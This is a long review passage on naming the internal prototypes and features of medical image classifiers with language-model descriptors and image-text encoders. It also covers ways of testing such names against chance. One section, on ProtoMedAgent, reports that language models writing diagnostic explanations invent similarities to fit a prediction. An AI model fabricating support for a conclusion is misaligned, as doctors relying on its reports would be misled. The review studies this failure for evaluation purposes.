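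Finding enough images is difficult. The 2,458 training mammograms in CBIS-DDSM average about 19 per category, so the rarer combinations, which are the informative ones, may have only a handful each. Routine clinical records won't easily supply the missing examples. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (2025) found that the most common description of a mass in screening reports was simply "mass", because many radiologists prefer to leave the details for a later diagnostic examination.

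The comparison can control only for features that someone has labelled, however many images are available. Pathak and colleagues scored masses on shape and margin but not on density, so a prototype that detects density could still be mistaken for one that detects spicules.

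## Matching internal representations to descriptors written by language models

In seconds, a language model can list descriptors for any diagnosis, including features such as density that an annotated dataset may leave out. A vision-language model can then pick the descriptor that best matches each prototype's image patches, which lets a researcher name every prototype in a classifier without lesion outlines or an expert. However, in its simplest form the procedure names every prototype even if no descriptor on the list fits.

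### From a prompt to a name

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-4 which visual attributes help identify a given disease in a chest X-ray. For fluid around the lung, the list included blunted costophrenic angles (the sharp corners between the ribs and the diaphragm) and "layering fluid on lateral decubitus films". The second sign appears only when the patient lies on one side, so a standard upright X-ray can't show it. Unless someone removes it from the list, it could still be used to name a prototype.

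The wording of the prompt affects which descriptors a language model produces. Yan and colleagues also tried asking for attributes that distinguish several diseases from one another, which favours such attributes over those merely typical of one disease. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human Knowledge with Visual Concepts Towards Explainable Medical Image Classification*, first asked for general criteria, such as border and colour, and then for each disease's typical appearance under each criterion. "Smooth, well-defined margins" is then an alternative to "uneven edges" rather than to a description of colour.

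Next, the researcher filters the list. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), Akash, Bhusal and colleagues kept 25 descriptors per class after removing filler words, near-duplicates and anything that overlapped with the class name. The last filter is important because "malignant-looking mass" would match almost any malignant prototype. But a descriptor can reveal the diagnosis without naming it. In *Few-Shot Learning from Gigapixel Images via Hierarchical Vision-Language Alignment and Modeling* (2025), language models could usually guess the type of cancer from generated descriptions alone.

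A text encoder then turns each descriptor into a vector. These vectors can miss distinctions that matter to doctors, even when the encoder was trained on medical data. *MApLe* (2026) found that one medical text encoder gave opposite states of a finding similarity scores almost as high as those for two mentions of the same state.

Unless the classifier works inside the vision-language model's own space, the researcher has to represent each prototype by passing its top patches through that model's image encoder and averaging the results. A ProtoPNet prototype has its own vector, but that vector lies in the classifier's feature space, whose axes are unrelated to those of a CLIP-type model. Its cosine with a text vector would be meaningless even if both had 512 dimensions. PIP-Net has no prototype vectors to compare.

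Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, did this for individual neurons. Applied to prototype $j$ with patches $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and descriptors $d_k$, their recipe is

$$v_j=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m F(x_i),\qquad a_{jk}=\cos(v_j,T(d_k))-\cos(v_j,T(\varnothing)),\qquad \text{name}(j)=\arg\max_k a_{jk}$$

where $F$ is the image encoder, $T$ the text encoder and $\varnothing$ an empty phrase. Subtracting the empty phrase's similarity doesn't change which descriptor comes first, but it gives the researcher grounds for leaving a prototype unnamed. If no descriptor fits better than an empty phrase, no $a_{jk}$ is above zero.

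Finally, the researcher summarises the results across all prototypes, for example by reporting the share that received a name, the average similarity between each prototype and its best-matching descriptor, or the share of names that agree with an expert's.

### How the choices change the name

The invented similarities below illustrate how close the candidate descriptors' scores may be. They are for one prototype from the hypothetical mammogram classifier, computed first with tight patches and then with crops that include the whole mass.

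| Descriptor | Tight patch | Whole mass |
|---|---|---|
| Spiculated margin | 0.312 | 0.309 |
| Irregular shape | 0.308 | 0.318 |
| High density | 0.301 | 0.312 |
| Empty phrase | 0.290 | 0.295 |

The prototype is named "spiculated margin" with the tight patches and "irregular shape" with the wider crops. If the researcher requires a descriptor to score at least 0.025 higher than the empty phrase, the prototype gets no name with either crop. If the language model had left spiculation off its list, the name would be "irregular shape" with both. The classifier is the same in every case, so a name chosen this way partly reflects the researcher's settings.

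In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026), Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues measured the effect of several such choices on real classifiers of tissue slides. They explained the classifiers using 989 pathology terms extracted from the captions of teaching videos. A language model turned the terms that contributed most to each class into a short description. A language model then scored each description against a reference that pathologists had curated, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These scores correlated at 0.87 with a pathologist's.

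With plain cosine similarity, the descriptions scored 0.11. Descriptions built from randomly chosen terms scored 0.09, and the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.58$). Keeping only the 25 most similar terms for each piece of tissue raised the score to 0.31. A method that makes the terms compete raised it further, to between 0.47 and 0.50. It approximates the image vector $v$ as a sum of a few term vectors $t_k$, which amounts to finding weights that minimise

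$$\Big\lVert v-\sum_k w_k t_k\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k w_k,\qquad w_k\ge 0$$

The second term penalises the use of many descriptors. If "spiculated margin" and "irregular shape" have similar vectors, both get a high cosine similarity for the same image. But once one accounts for the image, the other adds little and may get a weight of zero. This removes many spurious descriptors, though it can also drop a correct one. Lazard and colleagues found signs of this drawback on representative patches, where the penalised method scored individual terms less accurately than cosine similarity did.

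The encoder made a similarly large difference. Three pathology encoders all supported accurate classification, with AUCs above 0.86, but the descriptions scored 0.50 with one and 0.27 and 0.22 with the others. A classifier's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the same encoder can be used to name what the classifier relies on. Shortening the list of terms from 989 to 97 significantly lowered the score, and lengthening it to 3,346 did not raise it. Adding the specific terms that the list had lacked helped more, raising the score by 5 points on average.

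Lazard and colleagues explained a linear classifier that works on one pooled vector per slide and has no prototypes. Plain cosine matching failed there, and it could also fail for prototypes because the matching step is the same.

### Agreement by chance and the shuffled-descriptor test

The largest number in a list exists whatever the numbers are, so the best match always yields a name. Suppose that a classifier has 20 prototypes, an expert has named each of them, and the list contains 10 equally likely descriptors. A random name agrees with the expert's with probability 1/10, so the expected number of agreements is

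$$20\times\tfrac{1}{10}=2$$

Four or more agreements would occur by chance about 13% of the time, and five or more about 4% of the time. Four agreements out of 20 would therefore be weak evidence that the procedure works at all.

A high similarity between a prototype and its best-matching descriptor isn't reliable evidence that the descriptor is right, because the highest similarity rises with the number of descriptors. If no descriptor were right and the similarities were pure noise with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 10 descriptors would average 0.28, the best of 100 would average 0.30, and the best of 1,000 would average 0.31.

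In practice, some descriptors are more likely than others. Suppose the expert labels 8 of the 20 prototypes "spiculated margin", and the automatic procedure gives that name to 15 of them because the encoder is biased towards it. Even if the procedure assigned its names to prototypes at random, we would expect $8\times15/20=6$ agreements on this name alone. Seven agreements would then be unremarkable, although they would occur by chance only about once in 400 tries if all ten descriptors were equally likely.

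A shuffled-descriptor test takes these frequencies into account. The researcher counts the agreements between the automatic names and the expert's, then shuffles the automatic names among the prototypes and counts again. Each shuffle uses every name as often as the original did, but breaks the link between names and prototypes. After, say, 9,999 shuffles, the $p$-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with at least as many agreements}}{10{,}000}$$

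The shuffling should stay within each diagnosis. Suppose 10 prototypes are malignant and 10 benign, and each diagnosis has five typical descriptors. A procedure that recognises only the diagnosis and picks one of its five descriptors at random would average 4 agreements. Shuffling names across all 20 prototypes would reduce that average to 2, so the procedure would appear to match descriptors better than chance. Shuffling within each diagnosis would leave the average at 4.

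The test needs something to compare the names with. If no expert has named the prototypes, the researcher can choose each name using half of the prototype's patches and check whether it also has the highest similarity on the other half, with names shuffled between prototypes as the baseline. Shuffling the descriptors and recomputing each prototype's highest similarity would not provide a baseline, because relabeling the list leaves that value unchanged. To interpret the similarities themselves, the researcher could also compare them with those from an equally long list of unrelated words, and with those from randomly chosen lesion patches in place of the prototype's own.

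*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) compares six melanoma classifiers with 18 others trained on shuffled diagnosis labels. The 18 could not have learned from those labels which features indicate melanoma, so any effect a concept has in them reflects the measuring procedure or accidents of training. A concept's effect therefore counts as a finding only if its average in the six classifiers exceeds the 95th percentile of the 18.

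Passing a shuffled-descriptor test would show that the names carry information about the prototypes' patches, but not whether a prototype responds to spicules or to the density that often accompanies them. The vision-language model receives only the patches and may name whichever feature is easier for it to match with text.

### Describing a classifier with weighted words

An early attempt to put a medical classifier into words treated the classifier as a whole. Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors, which gave a vector of weights $\beta$. They then used ChatGPT to draw up 14 general adjectives in opposing pairs, such as "round" and "pointed", and looked for the combination of word vectors closest to $\beta$:

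$$\hat\beta=\sum_{k=1}^{14}c_k\,t_k$$

A positive $c_k$ links the word to malignancy. The analysis was run separately on breast masses from CBIS-DDSM, where the classifier had an AUC of 0.715, and on skin lesions, where the classifier had an AUC of 0.831.

Most of the highest-weighted words made clinical sense. "Asymmetric" and "large" pointed to malignant breast masses, and "round" and "symmetric" to benign ones. For skin lesions, "coarse" pointed to melanoma and "smooth" to a harmless lesion, but "asymmetric" had a moderate weight in the benign direction, contrary to clinical expectation. Since the words came in opposing pairs, even a random procedure would get many directions right.

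The cosine between $\hat\beta$ and the actual weights was only 0.11 for breast masses and 0.10 for skin lesions. Because $\hat\beta$ is the closest combination of the 14 words to the weights, squaring the cosine gives the share of the weight vector's squared length that the words account for, about 1%. On average, 14 random directions would account for 2.7% in a space of 512 dimensions and 1.8% in one of 768, the usual sizes for CLIP models of this kind. This baseline is rough because word vectors are not spread evenly through the space, and 14 unrelated words would make a better one. Still, the description left out almost everything that determined the classifier's output. Agarwal and colleagues say that much remains to be identified, and suggest shortcuts as one possibility.

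People with no medical background who were given the top words could classify the images at what the paper calls a non-trivial level. This is evidence that the words describe real differences between benign and malignant lesions, but not that the classifier uses those differences, since the words could help people just as much if the classifier relied on something else.

### Language-model estimates in place of concept labels

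A language model can also supply numbers, such as the probability that a melanoma has an atypical network. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2025) uses such probabilities in a method called PCP (Prior-guided Concept Predictor). If the probability is 0.97, then each time a melanoma image is used in training, PCP labels the atypical network as present with a 97% chance, without anyone checking the image for it. These surrogate labels are used to train a model that predicts named concepts. A further penalty pulls the model's average prediction for each diagnosis towards the probability the language model supplied.

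Nahiduzzaman and colleagues could check the predicted concepts against expert labels on two datasets. The figures are F1 scores, which combine missed concepts and false alarms into a single number out of 100.

| Method | Skin lesions (PH2) | White blood cells (WBCatt) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real concept labels | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| PCP | 69.0 | 79.0 |
| Best CLIP-type model without further training | 43.8 | 41.4 |

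PCP did much better than matching images to text directly, and came within 10 points of training on real labels. But the researchers used probabilities from a language model only for two other datasets, one of skin lesions and one of chest X-rays. Neither has concept labels, so they could score only the diagnoses. F1 scores reached 79.9 for skin lesions and 84.3 for chest X-rays, compared with 85.9 and 88.2 for an ordinary network. How well PCP predicts concepts from a language model's probabilities is therefore unknown.

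Even on the labelled data, agreement with the probabilities is weak evidence of concept alignment. PCP's average predicted probability of an atypical network in PH2 melanomas was 0.00 without the penalty and 0.97, the specified value, with it. Yet the F1 score for that concept was only 61.1. A model could reach the right average by recognising melanoma from any cue and then reporting an atypical network in 97% of cases. The concept score would then contain information about the diagnosis that is unrelated to the named concept, a problem known as leakage. PCP has no prototypes, but judging prototypes by how often their names suit the diagnosis would have the same problem.

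### Naming the features of sparse autoencoders

Much of the 2026 work on automatic naming concerns sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the internal vectors of an existing model. It rewrites each vector $f$ as another vector $z$, usually much longer, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs $f$ from $z$. A common version is

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e f+b_e),\qquad \hat f=W_d z+b_d,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert f-\hat f\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

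ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the last term penalises non-zero entries. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature. Researchers hope that each feature responds to one recognisable thing, whereas an entry of $f$ may respond to several. They add features afterwards to describe what the original model represents. Unlike prototype scores, features are not normally used to compute the original model's output.

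*MedConcept* (Haque, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) uses Merlin, a vision-language model for abdominal CT scans, as the existing model. The researchers collected terms from a large medical vocabulary and had ChatGPT add synonyms. Column $j$ of $W_d$ is the direction that feature $j$ contributes to Merlin's vector, so they could compare it directly with the terms' text vectors. They gave each feature the term with the highest cosine and did not allow any feature to stay unnamed.

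To check the names, they gave MedGemma, a medical language model, the names of each scan's most active features and the radiologist's report. MedGemma classified each name as aligned with the report, unaligned or uncertain. Among the top 25 names, the median share that aligned with the report was about 30–35% on one dataset. On the other, it was below 10%, and over 80% of names were unaligned.

An unaligned name isn't necessarily wrong, because radiologists don't write down everything that is visible. Haque and colleagues suspect that differences in how densely the reports were written explain much of the gap between the datasets. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) extracted features from the same CT model. Nearly half of the imaging features they had linked to future disease were not consistently documented in reports.

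An aligned name isn't necessarily right either. If a term fits a third of all reports, a feature given that term at random would be aligned a third of the time. *MedConcept* gives no chance baseline, so a score of 30–35% is hard to interpret. Comparing each scan's names with another patient's report would provide a baseline. A large drop in alignment would show that the names reflect something about the individual patient.

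In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on vectors from two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, using 909,873 CT and MRI images of normal anatomy. MedGemma wrote a description of a feature from five images that strongly activated it, along with details such as the type of scan. A separate run of MedGemma then ranked five descriptions by how well they fitted the same images. The description written for that feature came first for 70 of 100 BiomedParse features and 83 of 100 DINOv3 features, compared with the 20 expected by chance.

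This result is clearly better than chance, but the test is fairly easy. The four wrong descriptions came from other features chosen at random, so many probably concerned a different organ or type of scan. The 100 features were also those that had scored highest for responding to a single concept. A comparable test for a prototype named "spiculated margin" should use "indistinct margin" and "obscured margin" as the alternatives, and should show the judge patches that were not used to choose the name.

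Wesp and colleagues used organ labels, not the language model, to judge whether a feature represented a single concept. They measured how much the organs overlapped between a feature's top ten images and how few different organs appeared in them. Of the features with more overlap than the average for random sets of ten images, 71% for BiomedParse and 66% for DINOv3 were at the most detailed level of the autoencoders. Roughly half of all random sets would also exceed that average, so exceeding it is weak evidence that any single feature represents one concept. Organ labels also can't show whether a feature separates two descriptors of the same organ.

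Both studies examine general-purpose models, so their features don't explain any particular diagnosis. Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) come closer in *CXR-LanIC*, which applies a related method to a trained chest X-ray classifier. They extracted about 5,000 patterns and trained a new linear classifier on them, which uses 20 to 50 patterns for each diagnosis. They planned to have a language model name the patterns but had not yet done so. Those names could mislead, because the method's input combines each image with its radiology report. A pattern could respond to the report's wording, and a name based on report excerpts would then look correct without describing anything in the image.

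### Studies closer to prototypes

Recent prototype classifiers mostly use text during training. *HistoMet* (2026) computes the cosine similarity between its visual prototypes and concepts initialized from a language model's descriptions. Training then adjusts the concepts, so they may not keep the meaning of the original words. *MedCORE* (2026) and *GRAPE* train parts of the classifier to match text, so high similarity afterwards is a sign that the training worked rather than an independent test of the match. *Libra-MIL* (2025) shows visual tissue prototypes beside textual ones, but its evidence that they correspond is a case study.

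No study seems to have matched the prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet or PIP-Net medical classifier to a language model's descriptors and compared the result with shuffled descriptors. The nearest equivalent is Dreyer and colleagues' work on a melanoma classifier. They used a CLIP model trained on skin lesions to name the 512 neurons in the classifier's second-to-last layer, whose values feed into the diagnosis much as prototype scores do. Their descriptors came from the ABCDE rule for melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving) and a list of known artefacts.

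Some neurons matched clinical descriptors such as "blue-white veil" and "irregular streaks", while others matched rulers, plasters and red skin. The researchers labelled 40 neurons as responding to artefacts and removed them, then tested the classifier on images with an added reddish tint. Accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by over 20%. The classifier evidently still responded to redness through other neurons whose names did not suggest it.

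## How reliable language-model descriptors and image-text models are as measuring instruments

A prototype that responds consistently to one feature may still get the wrong name if the language model's list of descriptors includes features that can't be seen in the image, or if the image-text model can't tell one kind of margin from another. Interpreting a match therefore requires some idea of how often these models make mistakes, and what kind.

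### Descriptions that identify a diagnosis without describing the image

*Few-Shot Learning from Gigapixel Images via Hierarchical Vision-Language Alignment and Modeling* tests generated descriptions by having two judges, GPT-4o and o3, infer which cancer each one belongs to. Four language models each wrote 32 descriptions covering two types of lung cancer and another 32 covering two types of breast cancer. Random guessing would get about 16 out of 32 right. In 15 of the 16 tests, the judges got between 28 and 32 right. For the other test, the paper prints 21, but the breakdown beside it (8 coarse descriptions and 23 fine ones) adds up to 31.

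The paper calls this an evaluation of the descriptions' faithfulness, but the judges were not given any slides. A high score shows that the descriptions distinguish the diagnoses in ways that fit what a language model has learned about them, but it doesn't show that a pathologist could find the described features in an image.

One of the descriptions for lobular breast cancer is "Loss of E-cadherin Expression". E-cadherin is a protein that holds cells together, and pathologists usually test for it with a special stain. An ordinary slide shows only the consequences of its loss, such as loosely scattered cells, but the loss is so typical of lobular cancer that a well-informed judge would guess correctly anyway. Other descriptions name the cancer. One says that the absence of glands "differentiates ILC from IDC", the abbreviations for the two breast cancers. Such phrases gave the judges a strong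 hint unless the researchers removed them before the test.

The paper's other check also used only text. It compared fine-scale descriptions using the text encoder of CONCH, a pathology image-text model. Descriptions of the same concept had an average similarity of 0.44 to 0.56, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for different concepts. This difference matters because an encoder that gave all the descriptions nearly the same vector could not choose between them. But it doesn't show that the vectors match the right images, and no pathologist had yet verified the descriptions.

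A better test of the list would show pathologists slides without the diagnosis and ask which descriptors they can see. Descriptors that they can't see, or can't agree on, should come off the list. Descriptors of absence, such as "Lack of Papillary Structures", need particular care. Some text encoders give opposite statements similar vectors (see the previous section), so this descriptor could match slides full of papillary structures.

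### Random words in place of descriptors

Good classification accuracy is also weak evidence that descriptors match what is in the images. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, showed this with a method called WaffleCLIP. They started from an existing way of classifying photographs with CLIP, which combines each class name with several descriptors, as in "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape". With $F$ as the image encoder and $T$ as the text encoder, the score of class $c$ for image $x$ is the average similarity over its descriptors $D_c$:

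$$\text{score}(c,x)=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d\in D_c}\cos\big(F(x),T(c,d)\big)$$

Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptors written by GPT-3 with random words such as "foot loud" and strings of random characters. The table gives average accuracy over eight sets of images, including birds, food, pets and satellite photographs.

| Text added to the class name | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34 |
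| GPT-3's descriptors for that class | 58.56 |
| The same random selection of GPT-3's descriptors for every class | 58.16 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging over many versions of the prompt, regardless of what the extra words mean. Scoring each class by its best-matching descriptor lowered accuracy, when it should have helped if CLIP had been using the descriptors' meaning. But adding GPT-3's descriptors to prompts with random words and a broad category such as "food" did raise average accuracy slightly, from 59.47% to 60.21%.

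WaffleCLIP keeps the class name in every prompt, and the name accounts for most of the accuracy. The result shows that a classifier built on generated descriptors can be accurate for reasons unrelated to their meaning. This may also be true of medical classifiers, although Roth and colleagues tested none. The result doesn't show that CLIP can't match descriptors at all, because a researcher naming a prototype would normally remove class names from the list.

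Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for a measure that could separate meaningful descriptors from random ones. They removed the class names and described each image by its similarities to all the remaining phrases. They then found each image's $k$ nearest neighbours in this description, and again in DINOv2, a model that represents images without using text. The alignment score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

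$$\text{alignment}=\frac{|N_{\text{text}}(x)\cap N_{\text{image}}(x)|}{k}$$

averaged over images. On two sets of bird photographs and one of everyday objects, generated descriptors scored higher than random words, even though classification accuracy was comparable. A measure other than accuracy can therefore detect that random words carry little information about the images.

The score applies to a whole set of phrases, so it can't show that the phrase "spiculated margin" matches actual spiculated margins. It also depends on more than the phrases' meaning, since a fixed random selection of real descriptors scored even lower than WaffleCLIP's random characters.

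Lin and colleagues found another problem with comparing similarities across descriptors. They looked up the captions closest to each bird descriptor in a large collection of captioned images of the kind used to train CLIP. When a descriptor had many close captions, those captions tended to be less similar to their own images. They suggest that common phrases are vaguer, so CLIP can't link them to a consistent appearance. If this also holds in medicine, "irregular shape" and "spiculated margin" may have different typical similarities, and the one with the higher similarity may not be the better match.

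One remedy is to compare each descriptor's score with that descriptor's average. The model in *Few-Shot Learning from Gigapixel Images* filters matches in a similar way, keeping a pair of patch and description only if their similarity is at least half a standard deviation above that description's average on the slide. A researcher naming a prototype could subtract each descriptor's average score over all lesion patches from its score for that prototype, then choose the descriptor with the highest result.

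### How well encoders recognise clinical descriptors

The direct test of an image-text model is zero-shot concept recognition. Researchers take images that experts have labelled for a descriptor, use the model without further training to compute each image's similarity to the descriptor's text, and check whether images with the feature score higher. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random image with the feature scores higher than a random image without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

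Direct matching can be poor on medical images, as it was for the skin lesions and blood cells in the previous section. One likely reason is a shortage of relevant training data. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Derm1M*, report that only about 20,000 (0.13%) of the roughly 15 million captioned biomedical images in PMC-15M show skin. They assembled about 1.03 million pairs of skin images and text, covering 130 clinical concepts, and trained the DermLIP family of models on them. DermLIP outperformed earlier models at diagnosis and at identifying clinical concepts and artefacts.

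ConceptCLIP is a broader attempt, covering ten types of medical image. Nie, He and colleagues (2025) trained it on 23 million images with captions and medical terms, as described in *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training*. The training matches whole images to captions and image regions to individual terms. Matching regions to terms is closer to what naming a prototype's patches requires, and it accounted for 3.76 points of the model's performance. In zero-shot diagnosis on 36 datasets, ConceptCLIP's AUC was on average 6.81 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier model trained on varied medical images.

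These are substantial improvements, but an encoder can improve at diagnosis without getting better at telling descriptors apart. In the previous section's study of tissue slides, three encoders supported accurate classifiers but differed greatly in how well they described those classifiers. Even a high average AUC for concept recognition could include a descriptor that the encoder doesn't recognise at all. To name a mammogram prototype "spiculated margin", someone needs the AUC for that descriptor, preferably measured only on irregular masses.

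The training captions are another risk, because some in Derm1M combine the diagnosis, its place in a hierarchy of diseases and the visible features. A model trained on many captions that mention both melanoma and an atypical pigment network could learn to give "atypical pigment network" a high score for anything that looks like melanoma. It would then score well on recognising the concept in a mixture of melanomas and harmless moles. Measuring the AUC among melanomas alone would show whether it recognises the network.

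### Random and systematic errors

An encoder that makes frequent mistakes may still be useful if the mistakes are random. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies this for models that learn named concepts from surrogate labels. The paper calls learned concepts faithful if they match the true concepts, which is closer to concept alignment than to faithfulness in the sense of whether a diagnosis depends on those concepts.

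Let $f(x)$ be the network's feature vector for image $x$, $c^*(x)$ the true label for a concept, and $\tilde c(x)$ the surrogate label. For the standard training objectives they consider, learning from surrogate labels gives the same result as learning from true ones if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\,f(x)\big]=0$$

This holds if the labels are correct, or if their errors are unrelated to anything in the feature vector, because such errors cancel out over many images. Errors that follow a visible feature don't cancel, and the model learns the wrong concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of an image-text model that labels an image "boat" whenever it detects water.

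The earlier example of 100 breast masses shows how this could happen with two clinical findings. Suppose one labelling model gets "spiculated" wrong at random a quarter of the time. A second model always applies "irregular" and "spiculated" together, so it labels all the irregular masses as spiculated and none of the others.

| Masses | Number | Labelled spiculated, random errors | Labelled spiculated, always with "irregular" |
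|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular and spiculated | 32 | 24 | 32 |
| Irregular only | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Spiculated only | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Neither | 52 | 13 | 0 |
| Wrong labels | | 25 | 16 |

A model could still learn spiculation from enough of the labels with random errors, because three quarters of spiculated masses have the label, whatever their shape, compared with one quarter of the rest. A model trained on the other set would learn to recognise irregular shape and call it spiculation, even though that set contains fewer errors, and adding more images labelled in the same way would not correct this.

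Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same pattern on artificial images of coloured, patterned shapes, for which they knew the true concepts.

| Source of training labels | Accuracy against the training labels | Accuracy against the true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The model trained on randomly corrupted labels agreed with them only 75% of the time, because it had learned the true concepts and the rest of the labels were wrong. The models trained on CLIP's and DINOv3's labels agreed with their labels more often but were right much less often. Final classification accuracy was at least 0.99 in all four cases, so it did not reveal these errors. The images were plain shapes on white backgrounds, very different from the photographs that image-text models usually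 train on, so the error rates may not apply to medicine. The same mechanism could still cause errors there, since clinical findings often occur together.

The same distinction matters when a researcher names a prototype by averaging scores over ten patches. Suppose an encoder gives a spiculated patch a higher score than a non-spiculated one 65% of the time. If its scores are normally distributed and its errors on different patches are independent, the average score of ten spiculated patches will exceed that of ten non-spiculated patches about 89% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, this falls to about 70%, and if they are identical across patches, it stays at 65%. A prototype's top patches look alike, so the encoder is likely to make similar errors on all of them, and averaging will probably help less than it would if the errors were independent.

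### Surrogate labels compared with human labels

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared labels from three image-text models with reference labels on photographs of birds and celebrities and on computer-generated scenes. Each cell of the table gives precision, which falls when a model assigns wrong labels, followed by recall, which falls when it misses correct ones.

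| Labelling model | Birds | Celebrity faces | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

Grounding DINO was very reliable on birds and poor on the other two datasets. The generated scenes contain only simple objects in various shapes and colours, which the models must have encountered often in training. Debole and colleagues suspect the unfamiliar style of the images caused the poor results. A medical researcher therefore can't assume that a model that recognises "irregular shape" in photographs will recognise it in a mammogram.

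Poor labels also made the learned concepts less selective. Debole and colleagues measured this with a score that is 1 if each learned concept carries information about only one true concept. On bird images, a concept bottleneck model trained on human labels scored 0.75, compared with 0.60 for one trained with Grounding DINO's labels and 0.19 for one trained with CLIP's similarities. Yet the model trained with CLIP identified the species almost as well as the one trained on human labels, with an F1 score of 0.68 compared with 0.69.

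Some medical studies check the labels that image-text models produce. Hu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Explanation Alignment for Medical Classification*, asked GPT-4V for concepts and used BioViL, an image-text model, to label skin photographs, chest X-rays and CT scans. They compared a 10% sample of the labels with expert annotations. The annotations they cite come from SkinCon, a dataset of skin images, so this comparison can't verify the labels for X-rays or CT scans.

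A small sample may contain too few examples of a rare descriptor to measure how accurately a model assigns it. If a descriptor applies to 3% of 600 images, a 10% sample will contain about two examples. A model that never assigned the descriptor would still be right 97% of the time. Precision and recall for each descriptor would reveal this failure if the sample contained enough examples. To detect systematic errors, the researchers would also need to check which other findings were present when a label was wrong.

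Hu and colleagues' labeling method may work poorly for some descriptors. BioViL compares the concept with every cell of the image's feature grid, and the image gets the label only if the average similarity passes a threshold. Suppose a small finding occupies 2 cells out of 49 and raises the similarity there from 0.2 to 0.6. The average rises by only 0.016, which a slight change in the rest of the image could cancel. A prototype score uses the maximum over cells, so a prototype could respond strongly to a finding that the surrogate label misses.

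### Similarities written to fit a prediction

A language model can also introduce errors after the matching, when it turns the results into an explanation. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ProtoMedAgent* with a prototype classifier that uses lower-spine scans and patient records to sort patients into normal bone density, osteopenia and osteoporosis. A language model receives the predicted diagnosis and the most similar prototypes, and writes a report comparing these prototypes with the patient.

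The researchers say that language models in this position routinely invent similarities to justify the prediction. To measure unsupported comparisons, they had medical image-text models produce statements about the patient's scan and about each prototype. They then compared the two sets of statements to make a reference list of similarities and differences, and added differences in the clinical records. Precision is the share of the report's comparisons that appear on this list, and recall is the share of the list that appears in the report.

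| Report writer | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given the retrieved evidence | 46.2 | 41.5 |
| Language model adapted to the task | 63.1 | 58.9 |
| ProtoMedAgent | 91.2 | 78.0 |

ProtoMedAgent does better because a program computes the comparisons in advance and the language model is only allowed to put them into words. Another step checks the text and sends it back for correction. If the statements about the patient and the prototypes conflict too much, the system leaves out visual similarities.

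More than half of the ordinary model's comparisons had no support on the reference list, which is a serious problem for anyone who plans to show such reports to doctors. But every report writer received the same prediction for a given patient, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the errors came from fitting the comparisons to the prediction. Giving the model the same evidence with a different diagnosis would test this. If "reduced density in the upper spine" became a similarity only when the prediction was osteopenia, the prediction would be the cause. When a model names prototypes, a simple precaution is to hide the diagnosis from it.

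"Comparison Set Faithfulness", the measure used by Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, checks whether the report agrees with the system's own statements, so a report could score 100% while repeating an error about the scan. They acknowledge that the image-text models may share blind spots. Even if every statement is true, the classifier may have rated the two scans as similar for a reason that none of the statements mention.

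### What a low or high match means

A poor match between prototypes and descriptors could mean that they don't correspond, or that the instrument couldn't detect the correspondence. Suppose that 30 of a classifier's 100 prototypes really respond to spiculated margins. A weak instrument might label 60% of these and 30% of the other 70 as "spiculated margin", while a strong one might label 90% and 10%.

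| Instrument | Prototypes named "spiculated margin" | Share of those names that are right | Share of the other prototypes that respond to spicules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39 | 46% | 20% |
| Strong | 34 | 79% | 5% |

Before any test, each prototype has a 30% chance of responding to spicules. If the weak instrument finds a match, the chance rises to 46%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 20%. Neither result would justify much confidence about an individual prototype. If the strong instrument found no match, that would be good evidence that the prototype doesn't respond to spicules.

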